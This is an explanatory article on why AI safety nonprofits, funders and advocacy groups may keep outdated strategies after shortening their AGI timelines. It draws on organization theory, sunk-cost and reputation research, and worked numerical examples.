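# Why AI safety groups keep to old strategies after their timelines shorten

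## What it means for a group to keep to an outdated strategy

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and campaigning that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, including human extinction. Much of its planning depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI able to do nearly all the work that people do, will arrive. Over the past few years, many people in the field have moved their estimates earlier, often by several years. Some of them called in 2025 for a matching rethink of strategy, and in a 2026 survey the field's leaders described what they now want. Yet a number of groups have continued work they chose when they expected AGI later. This may be a failure to adapt, a sound judgement, or the effect of something that has little to do with AGI, such as a grant with two years left.

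### Groups, timelines and theories of change

Most of the field outside companies and governments consists of research nonprofits, funders and advocacy groups. Research nonprofits employ scientists and policy analysts to produce findings. METR, for example, measures how long a task AI systems can finish on their own. Many research nonprofits also train newcomers, as university student groups do on a smaller scale. Advocacy groups try to change what governments, companies or the public do. One of them, PauseAI, organizes protests and presses governments to pause AI development.

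Funders pay for much of this work, but they are not fully independent. Coefficient Giving, a major funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, works closely with one foundation, Good Ventures, and looks for other donors to back promising grants that Good Ventures declines, including grants to some conservative groups working on AI policy. Money also passes through several intermediaries on its way to a project, so the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running directory of who gives what, warns that its table may count some of it twice.

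A timeline is a person's or group's estimate of when AGI will arrive. People tend to quote a single year, but they usually have a spread of probabilities in mind. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide for student organizers from early 2025, reproduces the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's spread at the time, which gave 19% to 2025, 19% to 2026, 12% to 2027, and less to each later year. Half the probability fell before the end of 2027, and roughly a quarter fell after 2035. Someone with that forecast could give their timeline as 2027 and still have good reason to care about the 2040s.

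Forecasters also give dates for different events. The same guide cites Ajeya Cotra's median estimate, as of November 2023, of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Michael Dickens, who reviewed parts of the field for the research group Rethink Priorities, defines AGI as AI that matches the economic output of at least half of all humans. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) covers scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A group that switches from one of these definitions to another can appear to shorten its timeline without expecting AI to progress any faster.

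A theory of change is a group's account of how it expects its work to lead to the result it wants. Bridgespan's *How Nonprofits Can Use Intended Impact and Theory of Change* pairs the idea with "intended impact", the results for which an organization will hold itself accountable within a reasonable period. It contrasts both with mission statements, which are typically broad enough to fit almost any combination of programmes. A group's AI timelines limit how long that period can usefully be. A training group might expect a student to take a course, win a fellowship, join an AI company and do research that the company adopts. If those steps take eight years and AGI comes in five, the research will come too late to matter, however good the course was.

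### Why an earlier date can undercut a strategy

Training is the clearest case. Forethought judges outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The guide for university organizers explains that once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". It tells organizers to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something useful within two or three years, rather than telling them to stop. One reader objected that undergraduates often seem the better choice over two years, because people with little experience have produced some of the field's best work. So a shorter timeline may change whom a group trains well before it gives the group a reason to stop training people.

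Work on institutions is also slow. Forethought's examples are building an AI safety community in China, which would take a long time, and supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who need years to reach more influential posts. Basic theory has a similar problem, since a new research agenda helps mainly when other researchers take it up. *You Should Delay Engineering-Heavy Research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that new agendas and attempts to shape policy debate both rely on ideas spreading from person to person, and that they make sense under short timelines only if they can influence others before AI capabilities advance much further.

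Other work can be useful soon. If a test finds a dangerous ability in a current system, the result may reach the company's decision-makers within weeks. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques can also help soon, and Forethought rates them most valuable if timelines are short.

Some policy work suits long timelines and some suits short ones. Ideally, Dickens writes, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years building up a field of AI policy, writing reports until a consensus forms, and only then advocate for what they have agreed on. He thinks that by then it will probably be too late, and prefers drafting bills and talking to policymakers now. According to the summary of his review, much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI (AI able to change society radically) is more than 15 years away, while forecasts suggest a 25–75% chance of it within 5 to 10 years.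 This mismatch is what an outdated strategy would look like across a whole field. The claim is a judgement rather than a count of projects, and Dickens says that he spent three months on the review and has no background in policy.

A group whose timeline has shortened may still have reason to keep some slow projects. Forethought points out that some long-term work can succeed only if it starts early.

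### Inertia, escalation and reasoned persistence

Organizational inertia here means that an organization changes more slowly than its circumstances, or its own stated beliefs, call for. One possible cause is that people let sunk costs influence their decisions. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate this with two friends who have tickets to a football game. One won his ticket in a radio contest, and the other paid $12 for his. When a blizzard starts, the winner decides that the game is not worth going out in the storm, but his friend objects that he does not want to waste the $12. The $12 is gone whether he goes or stays at home, so it should not affect his decision.

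Escalation of commitment occurs when spending of this kind leads people to put still more into a course of action after signs that it is failing. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, use the term only for cases where objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise. They accept that in many situations the best response to a failing investment is to invest more. McNamara (2002) distinguishes three mistakes that often occur together: investing more than the prospects warrant, continuing past the point where a rational analysis would recommend leaving, and refusing to acknowledge that the project has deteriorated. The people running a training programme could make the second or third mistake even if its budget stayed flat.

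This research applies awkwardly to AI timelines. Escalation begins with disappointing results, such as a loan that goes bad or a product that does not sell, but a shortened timeline produces no such result. The programme may fill every place and its graduates may all find jobs, while its expected value drops because a forecast has changed. Managers who watch only their usual measures would see nothing wrong.

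A switching cost is what a group would lose by changing course, such as staff who leave, a grant it must hand back, or a year everyone spends learning. Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, suggest that costs which arise only if a project stops may be crucial to the decision to continue it. Unlike the $12, these costs still lie ahead, and the group can avoid them by keeping its current strategy. They are a good reason to hesitate, and sometimes they are reason enough not to switch.

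Reasoned persistence means keeping to a course because it is still the best one, judging by future costs and benefits alone. From the outside it can look just like inertia, since in both cases the programme runs for another year and the director defends it by pointing to the group's hard-won expertise. Motives are hard to determine even with good access. Brockner (1992) treats people's unwillingness to admit that their original commitment was a mistake as one of several explanations for escalation of commitment.

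### A test for inertia

Since behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, a case should meet four conditions before it counts as inertia:

1. The group's stated belief about timelines changed.
2. By the group's own reasoning, and after allowing for switching costs, the new belief called for other work.
3. The group could have changed.
4. It did not change, or did so late.

The first condition is that the group itself has shortened its timeline. An employee who posts a shorter estimate under her own name has not changed the group's position, and the group may not have one, because colleagues in this field disagree by decades.

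The second keeps outsiders from substituting their own views for the group's. Dickens may be right that advocacy deserves more money than policy research, but a research group that acts on its disagreement with him is not inert, even if it is mistaken.

Money often comes with conditions. A group may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose agreed with the donor. According to the guide for university organizers, student groups with Open Philanthropy funding may not engage in political or lobbying activities at all, so a group that depended on this money could not have turned to lobbying, whatever it came to believe about AGI. A group that had other offers of funding but never looked into them might have been able to change its strategy.

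Lateness in the fourth condition has to be measured relative to the timeline. Two years spent winding down old commitments is a small part of a twenty-year timeline but most of a three-year one. A pivot is a change in a group's main line of work, so a training group that switches from recruiting undergraduates to recruiting graduate students has adjusted, perhaps sensibly, without pivoting.

The second condition is the hardest to apply. In an invented example, a group runs a training programme that has cost $5 million so far. From now on, the programme will yield 100 units of benefit if AGI comes after year 6, and nothing if AGI comes sooner, because the trainees will not yet be in useful jobs. With the same staff and future budget, the group could test current AI systems instead. That would yield 60 units if AGI comes after year 1, which is 95% likely.

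The group can compare the two options by multiplying each benefit by the chance that AGI comes late enough for the group to collect it. Forethought recommends the same kind of reasoning, in which a planner weighs how likely each scenario is and how much a strategy would achieve in it. At first the group puts the chance that AGI comes after year 6 at 80%. Training is then worth 100 × 0.80 = 80 units and testing is worth 60 × 0.95 = 57, so the group is right to train people. Later it lowers the 80% to 35%. This example keeps the 95% for testing fixed for simplicity. Training is now worth 35 units and testing is still worth 57, so the group should switch to testing.

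The $5 million is not part of this calculation, so the answer would be the same if the programme had cost a tenth as much or ten times as much. If the money bought something that is still useful, such as a good curriculum, the 100 units already include its value.

The two options are equally good when the chance of AGI coming after year 6 is 57%. A group whose estimate of that chance fell from 80% to 60% would meet the first condition, because its timeline would have shortened considerably. It would not meet the second, because carrying on would still be the better option, by 60 units to 57.

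Suppose the staff are good teachers but have little skill at testing AI systems, which cuts the benefit of the alternative from 60 units to 30. Testing is then worth 30 × 0.95 = 28.5 units, less than the 35 units from staying, so staying is right even after the large change in belief. But the margin is small, since switching would be better if the staff could manage 37 units instead of 30. The staff who would have to learn the new work are also the ones estimating how well they would do it.

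In real cases, benefits do not vanish on a fixed date, and a group can divide its effort between two kinds of work. Few groups publish figures like these, so an outsider usually has to reconstruct the comparison from the group's written reasons.

### Five proposed causes

When a case meets all four conditions, something must be keeping the group on its old strategy, and there are five main candidates. The first is staff identity, because people come to see a kind of work as part of who they are. The second is donor expectations, which may hold a group to the work its backers thought they were paying for. The third is specialized expertise, which makes the old work easy and the new work hard. The fourth is the mission statement, which may rule out the new work, or seem to. The fifth is the harm to a group's reputation from admitting that an earlier strategy was wrong. Kelly and Milkman give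 the example of John Kerry, whose opponents in the 2004 US presidential election called him a "flip flopper" when he revised his views on the Iraq War.

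## Theories of why organizations change too slowly

Organization theorists and economists developed explanations for most of the five causes between the 1970s and the early 2000s, mainly for companies. Several of these explanations involve no mistake by anyone, so a theory can explain why a group stayed the same without showing that it should have changed.

### Reliability and the risk of changing the core

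The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave structural inertia theory its standard form in 1984. The theory starts from the premise that clients, donors and regulators prefer organizations that deliver the same quality every time (reliability) and can show how they used their resources and why they acted as they did (accountability). Kelly and Amburgey (1991) illustrate accountability with a health care provider that must show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment.

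An organization can meet these demands only if its structure stays much the same from one day to the next. It keeps its structure stable by writing down its goals and standardizing its routines, which also makes it hard to change. Outsiders favour organizations that meet the demands, and this helps those organizations survive longer. After enough closures, most of the survivors are hard to change, even if no manager ever resisted change. In Kelly and Amburgey's diagram, age and size also increase inertia.

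In Hannan and Freeman's theory, an organization is more likely to fail when it changes any of its core features: its stated goals, its forms of authority, its basic technology or the market it serves. It loses the tested routines and outside relationships that made it dependable, so for a time it is nearly as fragile as a new organization, even if the new strategy is better than the old one.

A training group may have a written curriculum, a new cohort every autumn, and a yearly report to donors on where its graduates found jobs. Each of these helps the group raise money but would be mostly useless if it took up lobbying. The theory therefore covers mission statements and part of what donors expect. Mission statements may matter least, since most are so broad. Grant agreements and job descriptions are more specific and harder to reinterpret.

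This account may not apply well to AI safety. Many groups in the field are small and young, which should make them flexible if the account is right, and there has been little time for the unreliable ones to close. The risk of failing after a core change is also a switching cost, so a director who keeps the old strategy because of it may be right. If the risk is real, some groups that pivoted will have closed, so counting only the groups that exist today will underestimate how many pivoted.

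### Dependence on funders

A donor who controls money that a group cannot replace can slow the group's change, even if the donor doesn't care about reliability. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) argued that whoever controls the resources an organization needs tends to influence what it does. The book built on the sociologist Richard Emerson's account of power, in which one party depends on another to the extent that it wants something the other can provide and cannot easily get it elsewhere. Jaquette's university lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, give the example of a professor who wants research money and a foundation that funds research.

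Three things determine how dependent an organization is on a supplier: how much it needs the resource, how much say the supplier has over who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Jaquette points out that every organization needs electricity, but the electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it. A foundation has more say because it can refuse to fund a group. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, explains that a resource that makes up a very small part of an organization's costs can still be critical if the organization could not function without it. For a group that tests AI systems, a company's permission to examine an unreleased model might be such a resource.

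The theory predicts that a grantee will keep an old strategy only if its funder moves more slowly than it does, or if its director believes so and never asks the funder. A funder that has shortened its timeline could prompt slower grantees to change strategy too. Funders also depend on others, as Coefficient Giving does on Good Ventures, so the slowest party may be two steps away from the group whose strategy looks outdated.

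Most groups also answer to several outsiders. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) consider this the theory's most distinctive idea and say later researchers have widely neglected it. The outsiders want different things, and satisfying one limits what the organization can later do for the others. An AI safety group that called for a halt to AI development might please a new donor but lose access to an AI company's models. Its existing work may be the only work that none of them objects to.

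Nienhüser describes how managers can respond to such pressure. They can comply, although compliance encourages further demands. They can also look for other suppliers, try to gain influence over their current ones, or give the impression that they have already met a demand. For instance, if donors began to favour work that produces results within two years, a group could describe its old programme as preparation for short timelines and change nothing else. Someone who read only its grant reports would think the group had changed its strategy.

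According to Pfeffer and Salancik, the unit that copes best with an organization's critical problems gains power and then tries to keep it. If circumstances change in a way that would weaken the unit, its members may prefer that their colleagues not notice. They also tend to choose successors like themselves, as when lawyers pick other lawyers. In an AI safety group whose trainers bring in most of the grants, the trainers may set the agenda and also be the least eager to discuss whether training people still makes sense.

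Researchers disagree about how well the evidence supports the theory. Nienhüser judges the support to be strong. *Resource Dependence Theory: A Meta-Analysis* notes that the results of the earlier studies it pools have not always been consistent. Wry and colleagues reviewed every article in 29 leading journals that cited Pfeffer and Salancik's book between 1978 and 2011, and found that the great majority cited it only in passing. The hypotheses that researchers have tested, and largely supported, concern mergers, joint ventures, shared board members and the replacement of executives, none of which closely resembles a charity's choice of programme. Nienhüser also points out that the theory does not specify when an organization will comply and when it will resist. The theory gives an investigator good reason to find out who funds a group, but it cannot predict what that group will do.

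### Skills that become rigidities

Some groups that can spend their money as they choose still find the new work hard. Dorothy Leonard-Barton's *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities* (1992) drew on 20 case studies of projects to develop new products and processes in five firms. A core capability is something a firm does distinctively well. Researchers had usually described it as a cluster of technical systems, skills and managerial systems. Leonard-Barton argued that all of these grow out of values, a fourth and often overlooked part. She called the harmful side of the same capability, which inhibits innovation, a core rigidity.

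A firm builds up one kind of knowledge at the expense of others. The Open University's *Core rigidities* says, "Companies, like people, cannot be skilful at everything." This specialization helps the firm until circumstances change, and then it can become a problem even if the firm has not got worse at anything.

Suppose a group that tests AI systems decides to draft legislation instead. It can hire two lawyers within months, but its promotion rules, which reward published experiments, will take longer to change, and its staff may still think of experiments as the real work. The lawyers get a small budget and junior posts, and their poor results after a year confirm everyone's low expectations. Clark Gilbert saw something similar in newspapers that spent heavily on the internet but ran their websites like printed papers.

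In the earlier invented example, a training group should switch to testing only if its staff could produce at least 37 units of benefit there. If they would produce 45 but estimate only 30 because they have a low opinion of testing, the group has a core rigidity. The director could check the estimate with a small trial. Similarly, Leonard-Barton says that development projects can reveal the need for change and lead the way to a new strategy.

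### Who "we" are

Values of this sort overlap with an organization's identity. In 1985 the organization theorists Stuart Albert and David Whetten asked what makes up an organization's answer to the question "Who are we?" As Talking About Organizations' *Stuart Albert* summarizes it, the answer combines claims about what is central to the organization, what distinguishes it from others, and what connects its present to its history. A pivot conflicts with all three, because it replaces the central activity, makes the group resemble others that already do the new work, and breaks with the past.

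Membership in an organization also becomes part of how people see themselves. Someone who has told her friends for eight years that she trains the next generation of safety researchers stands to lose part of her identity if her employer decides there is no time left to train them.

If identity is the obstacle, a group's resistance to a change should depend more on how much the change conflicts with its view of itself than on how much work it takes. A research group might readily replace half its topics but resist hiring one lobbyist. The other explanations don't predict this pattern. If the obstacle is a lack of expertise, difficulty should grow with the amount staff have to learn, and if it is donors, the difficulty should end once they agree to the change.

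Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, dispute the premise that identity endures. They argue that an organization's identity and image keep changing each other, which makes identity relatively fluid, and that this instability helps organizations change. For example, a group might keep calling itself a training organization while its training shifts from undergraduate courses to briefings for civil servants.

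"This is not who we are" may be something staff say after deciding to keep the old strategy, not their reason for keeping it. Interviews held after the decision can hardly distinguish the two. Statements that staff made before their timelines changed would be better evidence.

### A reputation for good judgement

The fifth cause, the downside of admitting that an earlier strategy was wrong, has the most exact theory. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes a series of investment decisions about one project. At each stage she receives private information about the project's quality, and able managers receive more accurate information. Outsiders see only how much she invests and judge her ability from that. She cares about both the project and their judgment of her.

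An able manager has good reason to trust her own information, so early on she departs further from what everyone expected. A new manager who wants to look able therefore overreacts, acting as if her information were better than it is. A few years later, the same manager can have the opposite incentive. An able manager's early decisions were probably close to right and need little correction, so a large change suggests that her early information was poor. To avoid giving that impression, an established manager responds too weakly to new information.

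The model's results do not depend on sunk costs or risk aversion, and they hold even if the manager values every gain in reputation equally. Prendergast and Stole relate them to psychologists' work on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with what they have done. The manager in their model can act as if she felt this discomfort even when she knows she was wrong, whereas laboratory tests of self-justification concern people who need to convince themselves that they were right.

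A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the penalty can be. Half of all directors are able, and their first judgement about strategy is right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the other half, who are ordinary. Each director later learns whether she was right, and reverses only if she was wrong.

Suppose that among 100 directors, 5 of the 50 able ones and 20 of the 50 ordinary ones will reverse their strategy. Only 5 of these 25 are able, so a donor who sees a director reverse should lower their estimate of the chance that the director is able from 50% to 20%. Of the 75 who do not reverse, 45 are able, so the donor should raise the estimate for each of them to 60%.

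The penalty is hard to remove because the donor has reasoned correctly. A director who has just found out that she was wrong will look 20% likely to be able if she reverses course and 60% likely if she doesn't. Suppose that half of the directors in her position, able and ordinary alike, say nothing and carry on. Staying the course is then weaker evidence of ability, and the 60% falls to 54%. The figure for those who reverse is still 20%, so the penalty for reversing shrinks only slightly, from 40 percentage points to 34.

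So far, every reversal in the example has followed from a mistake. Now suppose that in 40% of cases something happens that would make any director change course, however good her first judgement was. If donors can see that this happened, her reversal is no evidence about her ability, and the chance that she is able stays at 50%. If they see only that she changed course, that chance falls to about 42%, because they cannot rule out a mistake. The penalty for changing course should therefore disappear when observers can tell that circumstances changed.

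Shorter AI timelines look like a case of this kind. Forecasts have shortened across much of the field, and a director can cite them to excuse a change of strategy. The excuse is weaker for people who claim to be good at foreseeing what AI will do, because a donor may think that a better director would have shortened her timeline two years earlier, and so see the late change as a mistake.

If directors keep old strategies to protect their reputations, the director who chose a strategy should be more reluctant to drop it than her successor, who can do so without admitting a mistake of her own. If groups tend to change strategy soon after changing directors, that would support this explanation, though a new director may also change strategy because she has different skills or loyalties.

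A new group has a reputation to build and no earlier judgement to defend, which gives it a reason to announce a more dramatic forecast than its information supports. If it does, comparing its strategy with an older group's would overstate how slowly the older group has changed.

Fund managers showed a similar split by age during the technology bubble. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak, younger managers had invested more heavily in technology stocks, relative to their benchmarks, than older managers had, and that only the younger managers chased trends. But the paper was testing whether inexperience feeds bubbles, and inexperience could produce this pattern even if managers did not care about their reputations. The finding therefore does not favour reputation over inexperience as an explanation, or the reverse.

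### The hot stove effect

A group can also keep to an old strategy when it has no reputation to protect, no attachment to its work and no difficult donor. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell and March (2001) tried to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and resistant to change without assuming that they have either trait. Their explanation is based on learners' tendency to repeat actions that have succeeded. The hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on any stove lid, hot or cold.

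Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* argues that learners who overrate an option keep choosing it until further results correct the error, whereas those who underrate it avoid it and so never get the results that would correct them. Denrell extends the argument to learners who only choose the option less often. Their low opinion rests on a smaller sample, so it improves more slowly.

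Suppose training yields 50 units of benefit every year, while policy work yields either 90 or 30 with equal probability, for an average of 60. A hundred groups try policy work for a year, and each uses its result as its estimate of the yearly benefit. Fifty get 90 and continue, and their estimates fall towards 60 in later years. The other fifty get 30 and return to training for good, so they never learn that policy work is better on average.

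Then policymakers start to take AI seriously, and the average benefit of policy work doubles to 120. The groups that stayed in policy notice within a year or two. Those that left still estimate the benefit at 30, and their directors can truthfully say they tried policy and it did not work for them.

This is inertia without sunk cost. It starts with the groups giving up on policy work too quickly, which is the opposite of escalation of commitment. From outside it resembles specialized expertise, because the group keeps doing what it has done well, but it does not exactly match any of the five causes. A group could protect itself by occasionally retrying options it had abandoned. Shorter timelines make this less attractive, since a trial year uses up more of the remaining time and leaves fewer years to benefit from the result. Learning from other groups' experience takes less time. The effect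 should be weakest where groups share their results, including failures.

### Selection for tractable work

Except for Hannan and Freeman's, all of these mechanisms work through the decisions of people inside a group. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues that the field as a whole stays on the wrong work while its members respond sensibly to what they find. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Wentworth compares its researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

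In his example, two newcomers enter the field. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people cannot check. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge. He gets modest but tangible results, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. His progress is easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely. After many such cases, the field fills up with tractable work, whether or not it is the work that matters.

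Selection can also act on ideas. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and needs a safety strategy. He consults one expert whose views rule out racing and another whose views might permit it if read charitably, and he adopts a version of the second expert's views.

Wentworth does not think that selection explains everything, because newcomers avoid the hard problems before any funder could reward them for doing so. He calls this "flinching away". Carol, another invented researcher, begins to see why eliciting latent knowledge is difficult, doesn't know where to start, and switches within seconds to something easier. She comes up with reasons for the switch afterwards, and if someone argues her out of one, she finds another. This is similar to the hot stove effect, except that the discouragement lasts a few seconds rather than a year. Wentworth blames the field's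 practice of recruiting from student clubs, and would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and training of a physicist a few years past the doctorate.

The essay contains no data. Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and admits that many researchers would disagree. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones under his selection model.

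Selection can keep the field's mix of work out of date even if no group is slow to change. In Wentworth's story, Alice changes course promptly and for a good reason, and Bob has no reason of his own to change. The mismatch that Dickens describes between the field's projects and its forecasts therefore does not show that any particular group has failed to adapt.

One way to distinguish inertia from selection is to study new groups, which have no old strategy to keep. If inertia is the main cause, groups founded after forecasts shortened should choose noticeably different work from older groups. If selection is the main cause, the new groups should soon converge on the same tractable projects as the older ones. An investigator could also follow the same groups and researchers over several years to see whether the field changes because its members change their work or because some leave and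 others arrive.

Inertia and selection are easiest to tell apart when the old work is slow to show results and the new work is quick. A group that does basic theory and comes to believe in short timelines might consider testing current AI systems, which yields a finding within weeks. The inertia explanation predicts that the group will stay with theory, while the selection explanation predicts that it will move towards testing or lose its funding. A training programme is a poor test because it produces graduates whom donors can count, so both explanations predict that it will continue. Funders have some of the best evidence because their files include the applications they turned down.

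## Arguments that staying the course can be right

A group may have good reasons to keep its old programme after its timeline shortens. It can check them by asking whether it would start the same work today, since the answer cannot depend on money already spent or on the pride of whoever chose the programme. But the question can mislead a group with a half-finished project.

### Past spending as evidence

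*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people are right to take sunk costs into account in many situations. Past spending may carry information or affect a reputation, and it may also matter because money and time are limited.

Suppose a research group is three years into a four-year project to write a safety standard, at $1 million a year. The standard is worth 100 units of benefit if the group finishes it before AGI arrives, and nothing otherwise. The group now thinks there is a 90% chance that AGI is more than a year away and a 40% chance that it is more than four years away. Finishing the standard would cost another $1 million and yield an expected 90 units. Starting a similar one from scratch would cost $4 million and yield an expected 40 units, or 10 units per million dollars. If other work yields 30 units per million dollars, the group should finish this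 standard but not start another.

The director of this group should not stop the project, even though she would not start it today. She should instead ask whether the group would accept the project today, in its present state, if someone handed it over for free. The reason to continue is that only one year of work remains, not that the group has already spent $3 million. A group that had spent the same sum without getting any closer to the end could not use this defence. Most training programmes could not use it either, because they start again with each new cohort. For them, the argument is at most a reason to let the current students finish.

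Past spending can also be evidence of a project's value. *Mnemonomics* (2011), an economics paper, treats the sunk cost fallacy as a way to compensate for poor memory. Someone who has forgotten why a project began can take a large early investment as a sign that the reasons were good. This could make sense in a charity whose founders have left. But if those founders relied on a forecast that the group has since abandoned, the size of their investment shows only how good the programme looked under the old timeline.

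Information gained from past spending should sometimes count against continuing. *Mnemonomics* describes research in which geologists considered a project after one to four dry wells. The more dry wells there were, and so the higher the sunk cost, the less likely they were to support further drilling. A group that says it has learned from its past spending should be able to name something it learned that made the programme look worse.

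A group that abandons its partners halfway through a project may damage its reputation and struggle to find new partners. That future harm is a reason to continue, though a weaker one if the group has little time left to need new partners. It is also different from the director's wish to look like a good judge of strategy. The group can ask its current partners how much they would mind, and those who share its new forecast may not mind at all.

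### How long it takes to learn something else

A specialist with little time to learn a new field may do more good by staying in her own than by becoming a beginner in a better one. Suppose she produces 60 units of work a year in her current field. In the better field, she would produce 20 in her first year, 60 in her second and 100 a year after that. Moving would produce 880 units over ten years, compared with 600 for staying, but only 80 over two years, compared with 120. The totals are equal at three years, so cutting a timeline from ten years to two can be a reason to stay.

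This argument holds only if the old work produces benefits along the way. A group that tests AI systems and is considering a move into policy could use it, but not a group whose students need eight years to become useful, because with two years left, staying would not produce its benefits in time either.

Studies of scientists' careers have found that changing field sets them back, so a group is right to take this into account. It still has to estimate how large the setback would be for its own staff, and the experience of people who have made a similar move is a better guide than the staff's own expectations. Some groups would lose little. A funder can support different grantees without retraining them, and a charity's accountants can do the same job for a new programme. The argument is also weak for skills that the group expects AI to make cheap. For programmers who think AI will do nearly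 all programming within two years, their programming experience is a poor reason to carry on.

### Research that AI systems might finish

*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that basic theory can still matter when timelines are short, because AI systems may take over work that could otherwise need decades of human effort. Someone would then have to decide what the AI should work on. People who have already developed part of a theory can tell the AI to continue it, and can judge better whether it is worth continuing. Without this earlier work, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.

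The essay's main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how systems with goals reason and make decisions. It contrasts this with work more likely to be useful soon, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The argument holds even if there is no chance that AGI will come late. However, it gives little reason to continue training programmes, because an AI system can complete a proof that a researcher left unfinished but can't take over a student's career.

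In the comments, one reader points out that somebody has to assign AI systems to the research. If the leaders of AI companies think little of a research direction, they are unlikely to assign their systems to it. The reader concludes that researchers should build credibility and wide agreement on why their work matters, and put off engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering much easier.

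Another reader replies that company leaders hardly matter, since outsiders can already use models close to the best available and at least one company will probably keep selling access. Others doubt this because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling their best models once these become too useful for cyberattacks. If progress speeds up, a model three months behind the best could also be far less capable.

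The handover of research to AI systems also has to happen in time. As one reader points out, finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if catastrophic AI arrives even sooner. Some ideas, especially ways of checking the AI systems' work, must be ready before those systems do the research. For example, a theory of how to tell whether an AI can be trusted to do research is of little use if an untrustworthy AI has to complete it.

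Another objection is that researchers could spend their time on current systems or policy instead of theory, and that a flawed theory could entrench bad ideas. One reader who raises it accepts that giving an AI a half-finished paper is better than giving it nothing, but guesses that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. The same reader suspects motivated reasoning, since the argument for continuing suits people who already do this research. The reader gives no calculation for the factor of ten. Even if it is right, a theorist whose work has fallen in value from 100 units to 10 should carry on if she would produce only 5 elsewhere.

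The comments also suggest that the case for continuing slow work is strongest when the work is collecting data that takes years to gather. One reader writes that most research on ageing consists of collecting data about very slow processes, and that more data would make it easier for AI to take over the research. A fast AI researcher could analyse twenty years of records in an afternoon, but only if someone had already collected them.

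A theory group can test the argument now. It could give one copy of a current AI system its notes and an open question, give another copy only the question, and ask outsiders to compare the answers without knowing which is which. If the notes make no difference, the group has not yet produced anything that today's systems can use. A group that expects to hand its work over to AI systems should also be working differently, for instance by spending more time stating its problems clearly. If it cites the argument but hasn't changed how it works, it probably found the argument after deciding to keep its strategy.

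### A spread of bets

In another comment on the essay, a reader complains that people treat the scenario they think most likely as effectively certain, and so undervalue research that would matter a lot in others. This mistake does the most harm if a whole field makes it at once.

Suppose ten equally good groups each choose between quick work, which helps only if AGI comes early, and slow work, which helps only if it comes late. Each extra group doing the same work adds less than the one before, with four groups achieving twice as much as one and nine achieving three times as much. If the chance of early AGI is 30%, the best split is two groups on quick work and eight on slow work. If the chance rises to 70%, the best split is eight on quick work and two on slow. Six groups should therefore switch, but two should stay with slow work even if all ten directors now expect AGI to come early.

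However, each of the eight slow groups can claim to be one of the two that should stay the course. To justify this, a director would have to know what the other groups are doing and show that hers is among the best placed to continue. She could ask whether she would still choose slow work if she were founding her group today, with everyone else's projects already under way. Funders can often answer this better because they see many groups' plans. If Dickens is right that much current safety work suits timelines of more than 15 years, the field may already have too many slow projects.

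### If AGI comes later than the median

A group can also have reasons to prepare for a late AGI whatever the rest of the field does, because half the probability in its own forecast lies beyond the median. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo directs, publishes estimates for when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that Eli Lifland's median in August 2026 was January 2030, but that he left a one-in-ten chance of a date after October 2070. Brendan Halstead put the chance of a date after January 2035 at 20%, according to the AI Futures Project.

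Suppose a training programme is useful only if the automated coder comes after January 2035. On Halstead's August figures, its benefit in that case would have to be five times that of work that helps immediately. That is possible, since a student recruited now might have decades of useful work ahead. But the group could stop now and restart the programme in 2030 if AI had advanced more slowly than it feared. If restarting would deliver half the original benefit, continuing now adds only the other half, so the programme's full benefit would have to be ten times that of work that helps immediately.

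The argument is therefore strongest for work that a group cannot restart. If a team took ten years to assemble and would scatter within months, closing it could mean losing it for good. A group that relies on this argument should be able to say when its work will produce results and how likely it thinks AGI is to arrive after that. It should give donors the same probability. A group that tells donors AGI is two years away cannot defend its programme by saying AGI may not arrive until the 2040s, unless it can explain how both claims can be true.

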